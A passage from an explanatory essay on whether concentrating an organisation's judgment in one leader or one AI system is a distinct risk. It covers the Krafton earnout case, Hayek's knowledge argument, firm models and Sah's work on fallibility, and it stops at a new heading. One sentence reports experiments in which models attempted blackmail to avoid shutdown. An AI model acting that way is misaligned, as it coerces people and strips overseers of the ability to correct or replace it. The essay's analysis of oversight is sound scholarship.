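# Concentration of judgment in one leader or one AI system, and whether it is a distinct risk

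## What it means for judgment to be concentrated

Judgment is concentrated when one mind, human or artificial, in effect settles an organisation's important decisions. Under dispersed judgment, several people or systems form their own views, and those views affect the result. Kings, generals and company founders are older examples of concentrated judgment. AI systems that can read a balance sheet, draft a strategy and carry it out have made a newer kind possible, and some writers now propose companies run by AI. The advantages of concentrated judgment include speed and a consistent plan, but there may be nobody else in a position to notice a mistake.

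Suppose a company must decide whether to buy a smaller rival.

A board might debate whether to buy a rival company. The directors read a valuation, the finance chief thinks the price is too high, and a director who once worked in the rival's market doubts that its customers will stay. After two meetings, they approve a lower offer. The offer changed because several people examined the evidence for themselves.

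A dominant chief executive might make a major decision alone. In April 2012 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's co-founder and chief executive, agreed to buy Instagram for $1 billion. According to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg negotiated and wrapped up Facebook-Instagram deal in 3 days* (2012), he bargained "mostly on his own" and informed the board three days after the talks began. The directors voted on the deal, but a person close to the board said that it "was told, not consulted". Fox Business' *In $1B Instagram Deal, Facebook's Board Was 'Told, Not Consulted'* pointed out that this was Facebook's largest purchase until then, and that the company had usually bought small start-ups. According to FindLaw, Zuckerberg held 57% of the voting rights, enough to pursue deals without anyone's agreement. All three accounts rest on one Wall Street Journal report.

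A chief executive might also take the answer from an AI. Something close to this happened in a Delaware court case, though the decision concerned a studio that the company already owned. In 2021 Krafton, a South Korean games publisher, bought Unknown Worlds, which makes the underwater game Subnautica. It paid $500 million and promised up to $250 million more if the studio's revenue passed a threshold. By May 2025 Krafton's finance staff projected an extra payment of about $192 million. Will (2026), the judge in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, found that Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, feared looking like a "pushover". A senior colleague warned him that dismissing the studio's leaders would probably not cancel the payment and might bring a lawsuit. Kim then asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Gioino (2026), in *A gaming CEO asked ChatGPT how to avoid paying a $250 million*, recounts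 that it first answered that the payment would be difficult to cancel. Kim pressed on and got a plan that called for an internal task force, a public message about quality and fan trust, a lock on the studio's access to the online shop Steam, and legal papers prepared in advance. Krafton followed most of the plan over the next month, and on 1 July 2025 it dismissed the studio's three leaders.

Or an AI might have the authority to act. The company gives a system access to its bank account and digital signature, and the system values the rival, makes the offer and signs. No person considers the purchase before it happens. Delaware law requires a company's directors to be human (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026, *How to Count AIs*), so today such a system would have to work under a human board.

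### Three questions

The concentration of an organisation's judgment depends on how many people or AI systems form an independent view, who can stop a decision, and who can replace the decision-maker.

A view is independent if its holder looked at the evidence and could have reached a different conclusion. A director who votes yes because the chief executive has already agreed to the deal has not contributed an independent view.

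A check is a person, body or rule that can delay, reverse or punish a decision, and a veto is a check that can stop the decision before it takes effect. Nobody inside Krafton vetoed the takeover of the studio, but the court later acted as a check by reinstating the studio's chief executive. It also extended the period for earning the bonus by the 258 days of his absence, as Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger (2026) explain in *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*.

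Replacement matters because a veto deals with one bad decision, while a change of decider deals with all those that would have followed.

| Who settles the purchase | Independent views | Who can stop it beforehand | Who can replace the decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| A board, after debate | Several | A majority of directors | Shareholders |
| A dominant chief executive (Facebook, 2012) | One | Formally the board, in practice hardly anyone | Nobody without the chief executive's own votes |
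| A chief executive who follows one AI | One, or a blend of two | The board, if it hears in time | The board replaces the executive; the executive can change the AI |
| An AI with authority to act | One | Whoever can cut off its access | The owners |

Kim's case is a "blend of two" because the AI supplied much of the method but not the aim. He wanted to escape the payment before he opened ChatGPT, and he worked on the plan with colleagues. A chief executive who also let the AI choose the aim would be much closer to the last row.

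### Judgment, authority and power

Judgment is forming a view about what to do, authority is the right to decide, and power is the ability to enforce the decision, even against resistance. Hill (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, where many people and systems may help form a judgment but only a few have permission to commit the organisation. Hill also distinguishes accountability, the duty to explain oneself to somebody entitled to ask.

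Judgment, authority and power can each be concentrated without the other two. If two hundred delegates each have one vote and none can coerce the rest, but all ask the same AI how to vote and follow its answer, judgment is concentrated while authority and power are widely spread. Only authority is concentrated when the head of a merger regulator alone may sign approvals, but signs what three separate expert teams conclude and relies on the courts for enforcement. Only power is concentrated when a founder has enough shares to dismiss every director, but lets the board decide on purchases, argues her case and gives way when the directors turn her down.

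As that founder shows, a leader can hold all the power and most of the authority and still take real counsel, so strong leadership does not always mean concentrated judgment. A sign of real counsel is that the advice sometimes changes what happens.

In the Krafton dispute, method, authority and power lay with different parties. The method came largely from ChatGPT. The purchase contract gave the studio's own leaders authority over its launch dates, budget and staff. The parent company held the power, controlling the Steam account, the website and the seats on the studio's board. Gioino reports the judge's remark that executives should exercise independent human judgment and not hand good-faith decisions to an AI. But the court decided the case on breach of contract, and Dhanawade and colleagues read the ruling as setting no new legal standard for the use of AI.

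Concentrating judgment often concentrates power too, but not always. Hassani's *Artificial Intelligence as Monism* (2026) argues that if AI becomes the single lens for information and decisions, it "necessarily centralises power", because whoever designs, trains and controls the system shapes what everyone else sees. That is right in many settings, especially where one company runs the system and can alter it at will. But if the two hundred delegates run a freely downloadable model on their own machines, its developer can no longer adjust the answers and has no means of enforcing them. The developer may have left a bias in the model during training, and the assembly still has only one adviser. Hassani also worries that a single framework narrows the variety of human judgment. This worry is about judgment itself and does not depend on who holds power.

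### Models, copies and agents

With people, counting views starts from one per head. AI systems need more care, because the word "AI" covers several things.

An AI model is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into a prediction, such as the words of an answer. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes a model as an architecture (the layout of the calculation) together with its weights (the billions of numbers set by training). A model does nothing until a computer runs it.

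An instance is a running copy of the model that handles one conversation or task. Thousands can run at once from the same weights, differing in what each has read so far and in the random choices each makes when picking words. One chip can serve many conversations, and a single conversation can move between data centres in different states, so instances do not match up one-to-one with machines.

The international standard reproduced in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) defines an agent as any automated entity that senses its surroundings, responds to them, and acts to achieve goals. Arbel and colleagues give the example of an agent that plans a poetry reading. It chooses the venue, the guests and how to resolve a clash of dates, and no person makes or reviews those choices. An agent can also launch copies of itself. In another of their examples, a household assistant makes seventeen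 copies to speed up the internet connection, and they ask whether that is one agent or seventeen.

How to count AI systems depends on the reason for counting them. Arbel and colleagues want to know whom the law should punish, so they look for a group of copies that pursues one coherent set of goals. Beckmann and Butlin want to count minds, and they find the strongest case for counting either each conversation or each character that a model adopts. Concentration of judgment depends on whether the copies make the same mistakes, which can be measured.

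Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 freely available models 529 estimation questions, which call for a rough numerical answer, and collected about 2.5 million replies. They split each error into a part common to all of a model's answers to that question and a part that varies by chance from one answer to the next. Averaging many answers cancels the chance part but not the common part, which made up about nine tenths of the variation in error.

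From this follows the effective number of judges, meaning the number of fully independent judges whose average would be as reliable as that of the actual group. If N judges have errors that correlate at ρ (0 for unrelated errors, 1 for identical ones), the effective number is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

If judges' errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), thirty judges count as thirty independent judges. Errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so thirty copies count as 1.10 independent judges. A thousand copies also count as 1.10, because the formula's result can never exceed 1/ρ.

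These were fairly small models answering one kind of question, and every copy was given the same prompt, so the exact figure will differ elsewhere. If a thousand copies instead read reports from a thousand branch managers, they bring in a thousand sets of facts. But they still weigh those facts in the same way, and an error in how they do so will show up in every branch.

### Degree, design and drift

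Concentration is a matter of degree, because the effective number of judges can fall anywhere between one and the headcount. Answers from different models in the same experiment had errors that correlated at 0.591, which makes thirty of them equivalent to about 1.65 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a panel of nine AI judges equivalent to 2.18. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if the judges were independent. A board that consults several AI products therefore disperses its judgment, but by less than the number of products suggests. Hill points out that adding contributors need not add independence, since different systems may reuse the same data or inherit the same framing. The same can be true of different consultants.

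The other two questions are also matters of degree. A colleague who can delay a purchase for a week is a weaker check than one who can refuse to sign, and a leader whom shareholders can remove once a year is easier to replace than one who holds most of the votes.

Some concentration arises by design. Founders write extra voting rights into a company's charter, and constitutions give presidents emergency powers. Arbel and colleagues propose that the human owners of an AI-run company give an AI manager a digital certificate authorizing it to take any action the law permits on the company's behalf.

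Judgment can also become concentrated by drift. Hill describes how permission for a narrow use silently becomes authority for a broader one, as when staff begin to treat a tool for summarising documents as an independent check on them, or when a recommendation takes effect by default. The two hundred delegates could have come to rely on the same AI in this way, each consulting it for good private reasons and none choosing that the assembly should have a single adviser. Drift is harder to correct than a deliberate arrangement, which has a date, a document and a person who can answer for it. People who know they are handing over a decision also have a reason to ask for a veto in return.

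### The question

Concentrated judgment would be a distinct risk if it could cause serious harm even when better-known dangers are absent, and if it needed a remedy of its own. The main dangers to distinguish it from are seizure of power, AI with bad goals, and dependence on one supplier. Seizure of power means that a person or group gains control that others can no longer contest. The MIT AI Risk Repository, whose definitions *Unmitigated?* (2026) reproduces, lists a related danger as "power centralization". An AI has bad goals when it pursues ends its makers did not intend. In experiments that Arbel and colleagues cite, for example, models attempted blackmail to avoid shutdown. An organisation depends on one supplier when it cannot work without that company's product and so has to bear the company's failures, prices and policy changes.

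*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a standard for claims about concentrated power that applies equally to concentrated judgment. Concentration alone does not establish catastrophe, and anyone who predicts one must explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. The case that would show a distinct risk is a company that ruins itself because nobody formed a second view, even though its chief executive has seized no power, its AI has the goals its makers intended, and the company could change AI suppliers tomorrow.

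## The case for a single decision-maker: coordination, speed and knowledge

The case for concentrated judgment rests on four claims. An organisation's decisions depend on one another, so someone who sees all of them can fit them together. One decision-maker is faster than several. One able mind produces a coherent plan, without the conflicting aims that bargaining can introduce. Finally, advocates say AI removes the oldest objection, that nobody at the centre could know enough. The claim about knowledge matters most, because a quick and coherent plan based on wrong facts still fails.

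### Decisions that depend on one another

Suppose two cafés in a chain buy flour together to get a discount. If one manager switched to frozen dough, that café would save money but the other would pay more for flour. The first manager, who is responsible for only one café, has no reason to count that cost. A headquarters that sees both sets of accounts can weigh the saving against the other café's higher costs.

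Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, add that a centre reduces the communication needed. If every café in a chain of n deals directly with every other, the chain needs n(n − 1) links, counting each direction separately. If they all deal only with headquarters, it needs n. For twenty cafés, that is 380 links against 20. Headquarters can also enforce a common plan more easily, since it can cut a stubborn manager off from the whole chain, whereas another manager can cut them off from only one café.

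Experiments on teams of AI agents partly support this. They give cleaner evidence than comparisons between companies because the experimenter can change a team's structure and keep everything else the same. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports that agents left to divide up the work themselves spent far more effort on messages and coordination than agents with tasks assigned in advance. This effort often grew with the size of the team.

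*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 set-ups, using the same tools, instructions and computing budget. Errors grew by a factor of 17.2 on the way to the final answer when agents worked separately and nothing checked their parts, and by a factor of 4.4 when a central coordinator did. A centrally coordinated team did 80.8% better than one agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into separate parts. But every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent on a planning game in which each move constrains the next. Kim and colleagues attribute this to memory: one agent keeps the whole history in one place, while a team has to compress it into messages and loses some of it.

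So a single agent works better on a task made of tightly linked steps, and several workers under one coordinator work better on a task that can be divided. Neither result holds for every task. On web browsing, where it helps to search in many directions at once, teams without a central coordinator beat the single agent by 9.2%. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) also warns that a controller that does all the planning, assigning and assembling can become a bottleneck.

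### Speed and coherence

Mark Zuckerberg settled the purchase of Instagram in three days, faster than a board that debated the price would have. Block, an American payments company, now wants similar speed across its whole organisation. Munis (2026) reported in Fortune that its head, Jack Dorsey, predicted the end of middle management weeks after the company cut its staff by 40%. In *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, Dorsey and Botha trace the corporate hierarchy back to the Roman army, which nested small units inside larger ones because it had to direct thousands of people with poor communications. They argue that if AI can carry the information, the layers only slow it down. Payments Dive quotes their claim that "hierarchy and middle management impede information flow". Sequoia's *Jack Dorsey* describes a design with AI at the centre of a circle and people working at the edge.

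Roelof Botha is a partner at Sequoia, which invested early in Block, and he is Block's lead independent director, so neither writer is disinterested. It is also unclear how far the design would concentrate judgment. If the AI passes information to people who then decide for themselves, judgment at Block could be more dispersed than at a company full of middle managers. If the AI also sets the priorities, it becomes the single central decision-maker.

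The argument from coherence usually starts from famous founders. In *AGI is still 30 years away*, a podcast conversation with the start-up founders Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the host Dwarkesh Patel argued that the most successful firms are those whose founder keeps a vision alive in the organisation for an unusually long time. His examples were SpaceX, Tesla and Nvidia. A list of winners is weak evidence, since it omits founders who imposed a vision just as firmly and went bankrupt. If the economist Raaj Sah is right that a single decision-maker produces more very good and very bad results, firms run this way would be overrepresented at the top of any ranking even if they did no better on average.

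Erdil's reply raises a different difficulty. A shared vision may matter in human companies partly because it keeps employees with their own interests working toward the same goals. AI workers trained to want what the firm wants would need it less, so the argument from coherence would be weaker for an all-AI firm than for a human one.

### Hayek's objection

The objection about knowledge comes from a long dispute among economists over whether a state could plan an economy. Ludwig von Mises began it in 1920 by arguing that without private ownership of factories and machines there would be no market prices for them, and that without prices a planner could not tell an efficient use from a wasteful one. In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner answered that a planning board could set the prices itself and correct them by trial and error, raising a price when a good ran short and lowering it when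 stocks piled up.

Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) moved the argument from calculation to knowledge. Hayek granted that if one mind had all the relevant facts, finding the best plan would be a matter of logic. But the facts exist only as scattered, incomplete and often contradictory pieces in many people's heads. A panel of experts might well command scientific knowledge, but he was thinking more of knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are sailing half empty or a foreman's knowledge that a machine stands idle.

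Hayek argued that gathering all this knowledge at the centre fails because circumstances change daily and because statistics lump together things that differ in location or quality, even though a decision may depend on those differences. He concluded that decisions should rest with the "man on the spot". That person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and prices supply this information. If a mine closes and tin becomes scarce, tin users don't need to know why. They see a higher price and use less, and so do makers of everything that contains tin.

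Some planners thought computers settled the matter. According to the Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, Lange called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age" in the 1960s and expected a machine to solve the equations in under half a second. In 1962 Victor Glushkov proposed a computer network to manage the Soviet economy, but the authorities refused to fund it. Faster computers overcome the objection about arithmetic but not Hayek's, because they still need the right numbers.

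Hayek complained in 1945 that theorists who hand all the data to one mind "assume the problem away", and a recent simulation has the same difficulty. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compares a computational planner with simulated markets in artificial economies of 150 industries. The planner's average loss, a score combining unmet needs, inequality, corruption and other failures, was 0.10, against 0.27 for the better of two market designs. But the planner had the table showing which industries need which inputs, and the simulated firms did not use it. In a typical run, 40.7% of industries had no firm. Fernández Salguero lists these flaws and concludes that the result does not establish that planning is superior.

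Hayek was writing about whole economies. A company plans centrally but can check its plans against market prices, so his argument gives a chief executive a reason to delegate. It does not show that one-person rule must fail.

### Headquarters and managers: a model

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig turn this dispute into a model that quantifies each side. In the model, a chain has a headquarters and two managers, who each run a café. All three can put effort into things no contract can specify in advance, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. They later divide the gains, and each puts in more effort when they expect a larger share of what it yields. The question is whether headquarters or the managers should own the cafés.

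The division follows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. It gives headquarters and each of the two managers the average amount they would add to joint earnings if the three arrived in random order. Managers can cooperate only through headquarters, so a manager who arrives before headquarters, as happens half the time, adds only what one person can earn alone. One time in six, the manager arrives after headquarters but before the other manager, and one time in three, the manager arrives last and completes the group.

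The model then uses a baseline of 1 for what a little extra effort yields when a manager, headquarters and one café work together. The coordination multiplier λ is how many times as much the same effort yields when headquarters directs both cafés together. The local autonomy parameter α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the baseline yield that the manager could still obtain without headquarters.

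If headquarters owns both cafés, the manager alone has nothing to work with, and the one-in-six case contributes λ/6. If the managers own their cafés, that case contributes only 1/6, but the manager's fallback adds α/2. The case where everyone is present contributes the same under both arrangements. Central ownership therefore gives managers the stronger incentive when

λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or, multiplying by six, λ > 1 + 3α.

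Headquarters always has a stronger incentive when it owns the cafés, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Central ownership can be better even when λ does not meet it.

If a manager working alone gets a fifth of the yield (α = 0.2), λ must exceed 1.6, meaning joint direction has to raise the productivity of effort by more than 60%. If α is 0.8, λ must exceed 3.4. If managers can achieve nothing alone, any gain from coordination is enough.

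Hayek's objection applies when local knowledge cannot be transferred. Suppose a café is useless without what its own manager knows. If headquarters owns two cafés but has only one of their managers, it can run only one café, so it gains nothing from coordinating the two. Central ownership still leaves managers without a fallback, so under this assumption the model always favours ownership by the managers.

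Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that λ is at least 1, so in their model joint direction by headquarters never makes things worse. This matters for concentrated judgment because it excludes cases such as a headquarters that forces an unpopular menu on both cafés, where λ would be below 1. The model also compares owners, not decision-makers, so its formula is the same whether the headquarters is one person, a committee or an AI.

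### How AI changes the result

AI changes the result first by making local knowledge transferable, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say it does in three ways. It makes existing records, such as old paperwork, searchable and usable. It learns know-how from recordings of skilled people at work, even when they could not explain what they do. And it finds patterns that no person could have listed, for instance in fraud detection. A shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive that a customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but executives at Walmart's headquarters may now know it better because they have detailed sales data from every till. Once the knowledge can be transferred with the café, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

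AI also raises the amount a centre can take in. For N identical managers and a headquarters that can handle only K cafés at a time, the sufficient condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

In a chain of a hundred cafés with α = 0.2, the required multiplier falls steeply as capacity grows:

| Cafés headquarters can handle, out of 100 | λ must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 12.0 |
| 25 | 4.8 |
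| 50 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1.2 |

Central control of a hundred cafés would need an implausibly large gain from coordination to be worthwhile if a human headquarters can follow only ten of them closely, but a gain of about 20% would be enough for an AI that can follow them all. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that by 2025, models could already process hundreds of pages or more in one pass and look up further facts as needed.

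Their early evidence comes mostly from retail. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a program at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to promote and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said, "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan." Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central staff decided what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers' share of sales has risen from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today.

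The retail shares are only weak evidence about the concentration of judgment, because they measure how much large firms sell, not who makes decisions inside them. A huge retailer could let its store managers decide for themselves. Mrs. Fields and Walmart are more relevant because their headquarters did take decisions away from shops, but they are two selected cases, and both began decades before current AI. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig caution that past trends may not predict what more powerful AI will do.

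Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list conditions that favour local control. Some information is hard to record, such as a customer's fleeting expression. Rare situations leave little data to learn from, and people still generalise better than AI from a few examples. Some tastes are too personal to predict. When conditions change fast, people close to events may adapt sooner. Merger control, privacy rules and professional licensing can require control to be dispersed, and the public may want a human judge to pass sentence. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the technical limits to apply to a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves. The economist Daron Acemoglu is more wary, concluding in *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?* (2023) that AI could in theory make central planning work, but that even benign centralisation has economic and political drawbacks.

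Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, doubts that AI favours centralisation. In a franchise, much of the hard-to-explain knowledge sits at headquarters, in marketing and supply, while local work often follows a written manual. If AI makes headquarters' skills transferable, a café owner could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that knowledge can also flow outwards, but think central control still has the advantage where decisions strongly depend on one another. The disagreement therefore depends on the size of λ in real industries, which neither side measures. Goldfarb also assumes that powerful AI spreads widely. Even then, if thousands of independent owners all used the same model, much of their judgment would come from one source.

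### A firm run by copies of one mind

Patel takes the argument for centralisation to its extreme in *What fully automated firms will look like* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), an essay on companies whose workers and managers are all AIs. His main example is an AI version of Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google. The human Pichai cannot supervise some 200,000 employees, so he relies on filtered reports. Copies of an AI Pichai could replace all 30,000 middle managers, plan every product, review every code change and answer every customer. A central "mega-Sundar" would send out specialised copies and then absorb what they had learned, which could make Google far more "the product of a single mind" than it is today. Google might spend $100 billion a year on computing for this central AI, because a single good strategic decision could be worth billions.

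The claim about copying already has some support. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 copies of Anthropic's AI model Claude write a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The copies worked in parallel without active human supervision and, for about $20,000, produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build the core of the Linux operating system. That task had a clear test, whether the compiler could build Linux, but a company's strategy has no such test before it is carried out. The estimation experiments also showed that copies of one model tend to repeat one another's errors, so thousands of AI Pichais would add a great deal of labour but hardly any independent judgement.

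Patel put his confidence that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work at 25%. He also acknowledges that a planner inside a firm needs an outside measure of success, which profit and loss supply in a market economy, and that a company that grows too large may drift away from what customers want without noticing. The case for one mind inside a firm therefore depends on other firms outside it. An AI that ran the entire economy would have nothing comparable to test its plans against.

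The other limit is the owners' ability to oversee the AI. Patel expects the usual conflict of interest between managers and staff to vanish when they are copies of the same AI, but the conflict between the AI and the shareholders to get worse. The AI would know everything about the company, while the shareholders would know, in his words, "roughly nothing". They might keep the legal right to replace it but have no good way to tell when they should. A later section covers trials of AI managers, which test less ambitious versions of the idea.

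In the recorded conversation, Besiroglu gave reasons why central planning might work better in an AI economy. Today the people who gather information mostly process it too, but sensors could send information to one central AI, which could be vastly larger than the systems carrying out its orders. But the economy would also become more complicated. Patel suggested that Apple could probably use today's computers to plan the economy of the ancient city of Uruk, but not that of the modern world. Erdil guessed that central planning would probably not be optimal, and added that nobody had thought the question through in much detail.

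### Which knowledge stays local

Hayek's examples cover several kinds of knowledge, and AI affects them differently. Some facts stay local only because nobody records them. For example, a shipper may profit from knowing which steamers are sailing half-empty, but a tracking system removes that advantage. For facts like these, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument is stronger than Hayek's.

Skilled perception is harder to capture in records. The Cosmos Institute gives the example of a bank manager who senses in a meeting that a borrower is in trouble. She responds to his posture, his rhythm of speech and her memory of earlier meetings, but could not list these cues. A model trained on transcripts and accounts would miss any cues that nobody recorded. This difficulty is real but may shrink. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who made this kind of knowledge famous, said that no schooling in the theory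 of the motorcar could replace a driver's skill, yet self-driving cars now exist. The Cosmos Institute accepts the example but replies that driving is a narrow physical task, while lending requires interpreting other people's intentions. That difference may keep the bank manager ahead for a while, but it does not show that a machine that takes part in such meetings could never learn her skill.

Other knowledge does not exist until somebody acts. In 1979 Akio Morita, Sony's co-founder, launched the Walkman although market research found no demand for a tape player that could not record. Data could not have revealed the demand in advance, because people came to want the product by using it. The Cosmos Institute uses this story to argue against central planning, but it also supports concentrated judgment inside a company. Morita overrode almost everyone at Sony, and a committee might well have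 dropped the idea. The wider economy was protected because Sony was one firm among many, risking its own money. A planner for a whole country could also run experiments, but it would choose which ideas to test.

### Knowing more and choosing well

Better information is more useful for achieving an aim than for choosing one. Hayek included this in his argument when he wrote of "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". A city could learn exactly how much each resident wants a swimming pool or a night bus and still have to decide whose wishes count for more. A company that aims for profit still has to decide how much risk to take and whether to favour profit this year or over the next twenty years.

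Thinking Machines' *The Future Worth Building Is Human* (2026) argues that intelligence alone is enough only in domains like chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed and easy to state and no relevant fact is hidden. Running a shop is different because its goals are mixed and change as people do the work. Thinking Machines is an AI company whose business is models that customers adapt for themselves, so this conclusion suits it, but the distinction is still useful. Given a stated aim, a stronger model will often find a better method than people would, as ChatGPT did in supplying much of the method at Krafton. But a better method doesn't make the aim good, and a decision-maker who excels at methods can pursue a bad aim further before anything stops it.

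### When speed is worth the errors

Veetil (2017), in *Coordination in centralized and decentralized systems*, simulated the trade-off between speed and accuracy. Agents numbered 1 to n start in random order along a line and have to get into numerical order. In the centralised version, every agent reports its number to a coordinator, who puts it in the matching position. In the decentralised version, pairs of neighbours compare numbers and swap places if they are out of order, over 1,000 rounds. With some probability, an agent reports a random number instead of its own. Veetil ran 10,000 simulations for each of about a hundred error rates and measured how far agents ended up from their proper places.

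The coordinator finishes in one round. The decentralised version takes many more to reach a comparable result, and the number of rounds per agent grows with the length of the line. But the centralised version is less accurate on average and varies more from run to run. If agent 3 reports that it is number 5, the coordinator puts it in position 5. The real number 5 then goes to the nearest gap, which may belong to number 7, so one false report displaces agents that reported correctly. In the decentralised version, a false report between neighbours causes one bad swap, which later rounds can undo.

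This result is partly due to the design, in which the coordinator hears each agent once while neighbours exchange information repeatedly. If every agent reported three times and the coordinator accepted a number that came up twice, an error rate of 10% per report would leave fewer than 3% of agents without a correct majority, and the sorting would still be quick. A coordinator that checks its reports is therefore a little slower but much more accurate than one that acts on the first report.

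Veetil concludes that urgent work is better centralised, which may be why most cities have one fire department and many housing agencies. Accurate communication also favours a central decision-maker, so better technology should make centralisation more attractive, much as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict for AI. But the agents in Veetil's simulation never lie and make mistakes only at random, whereas staff who fear the boss may all err in the same direction, in which case asking three times would not help.

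Urgency can also favour local decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that trading programs and military drones may have to react within milliseconds, faster than a distant controller can respond, and that vehicles on Mars must act alone because signals take minutes to arrive. A fire department needs both central and local decisions. One dispatcher can best assign engines to fires, because sending an engine to one leaves another uncovered, but the crew at the door has to decide whether the stairs will hold.

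## Undiluted error: why one decider produces more extreme results

A decider who has all the facts can still misjudge them, as when a fire chief sees the stairs clearly but is wrong about whether they will hold. Hayek's objection to central control was about what a central authority can know. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, raised a different objection, about how widely one person's mistakes affect others.

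Raaj Sah, an economist then at the University of Chicago, begins with the limits of human judgment. People absorb only part of the information available, often have to decide before they have thought a matter through, and have biases that neither they nor anyone else may notice. Some people judge better than others, but this is only partly visible before they take office. Any country or company should therefore expect some bad decisions, whoever is in charge, and the damage depends on how much the person making them controls.

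### One manager or many

Sah calls anyone with significant authority over a society a "preceptor", including political leaders, planners and senior officials. The fewer preceptors a society has, the more centralised it is. The preceptors' combined performance in one period determines the wealth, skills and equipment the country has at the start of the next, so the effects of good and bad decisions carry forward.

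He compares the country's wealth to a sum of money split equally among investment managers who work independently. An able manager is more likely to earn a high return, but the owner picks managers at random. The amount managed does not affect a manager's chances of any given percentage return. Under these assumptions, one manager and ten managers produce the same average return, but the result varies more with one manager because the whole sum depends on that person's ability and luck. The difference in variation is largest when managers differ greatly in ability and when one manager is compared with very many.

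The size of the effect follows from a standard formula. The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation. When results follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them fall within one standard deviation of the average. If each of N deciders controls an equal share, their results have the same standard deviation σ, and their errors are independent, the standard deviation of the total result is

σ / √N.

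Suppose growth under a single ruler averages 2% per period with a standard deviation of 4 points. Growth below −4% is then 1.5 standard deviations under the average and happens in about 7% of periods. If the ruler's authority is instead divided among 16 independent deciders, each as fallible as the ruler, average growth is still 2%, but the standard deviation falls to 4/√16, or 1 point. Growth below −4% is then six standard deviations under the average.

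| Independent deciders | Average growth | Standard deviation | Periods below −4% | Periods above 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 4 points | 7% | 7% |
| 4 | 2% | 2 points | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 16 | 2% | 1 point | About one in a billion | About one in a billion |

The first few additional deciders provide most of the practical protection. The drawback is that booms disappear along with collapses. The protection also depends on the deciders being independent. Sixteen ministers who defer to the same president, or who follow the same AI model, can all make the same mistake.

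Sah treats centralised and dispersed societies as having the same average only because he sets aside their other differences to isolate the effect of fallibility. He then considers two reasons why the centralised society might do better.

### Economies of scale and careful selection

Lenin hoped that all of society would become "a single office and a single factory". Soviet planners defended collective farming on similar grounds. One authority could allocate tractors to all the farms, and the planners expected the gains from coordination to outweigh the loss of farmers' incentives. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, λ represents these gains.

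Sah accepts that such gains may exist but argues that a very bad spell can do lasting damage. If a country's wealth falls so far that foreign lenders downgrade it, projects under way stop, credit stays expensive for years, and banks and industry suffer. A centralised country is more likely to fall that far, so its relative performance gets worse over time, even if it decides more efficiently in ordinary years.

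The strength of this reply depends on how much damage a collapse does. In the invented example, suppose each period of growth below −4% causes later damage worth 10% of income. The single ruler's country has such a period 7% of the time, so it loses about 0.7 points per period on average, and its effective growth falls from 2% to 1.3%. The country with 16 deciders loses practically nothing. Centralisation would have to add 0.7 points of growth per period to break even, or 0.2 points if the later damage were only 3% of income. Sah does not estimate the real damage.

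He also argues that coordination requires communication, which distorts information, and makes decisions wait for other decisions, which is a problem when conditions change quickly. This is a weaker argument for dispersal, because sixteen deciders who must all agree will also wait for one another. The delay counts against centralisation only if the sixteen can act separately.

The other objection is that when one person's ability matters so much, a country has good reason to choose that person carefully. Imperial China selected officials by examination for some two thousand years, and emperors sometimes supervised the examinations themselves. Britain took similar care in choosing its small colonial civil services.

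Sah thinks selection on merit is clearly better than bribery or nepotism, but he doubts that it can fix the problems of centralised rule. Once candidates understand a test, more of them pass because they paid for coaching. Tests also change more slowly than the abilities a country needs, and nobody can fully foresee which abilities those will be. A larger group of deciders is more likely to include someone who has them. In the invented example, a selection method that raised average growth under a single ruler from 2% to 3% would still leave growth below −4% in about 4% of periods, unless it also made rulers less variable.

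An AI candidate would be easier to examine than a human one, because a company could test it on thousands of past decisions before giving it any authority. That weakens Sah's premise that ability is hard to see in advance. His remark about coaching still applies, because developers can train a model on problems like those in the test. His point about unforeseen needs applies to any candidate.

### Growth under autocrats

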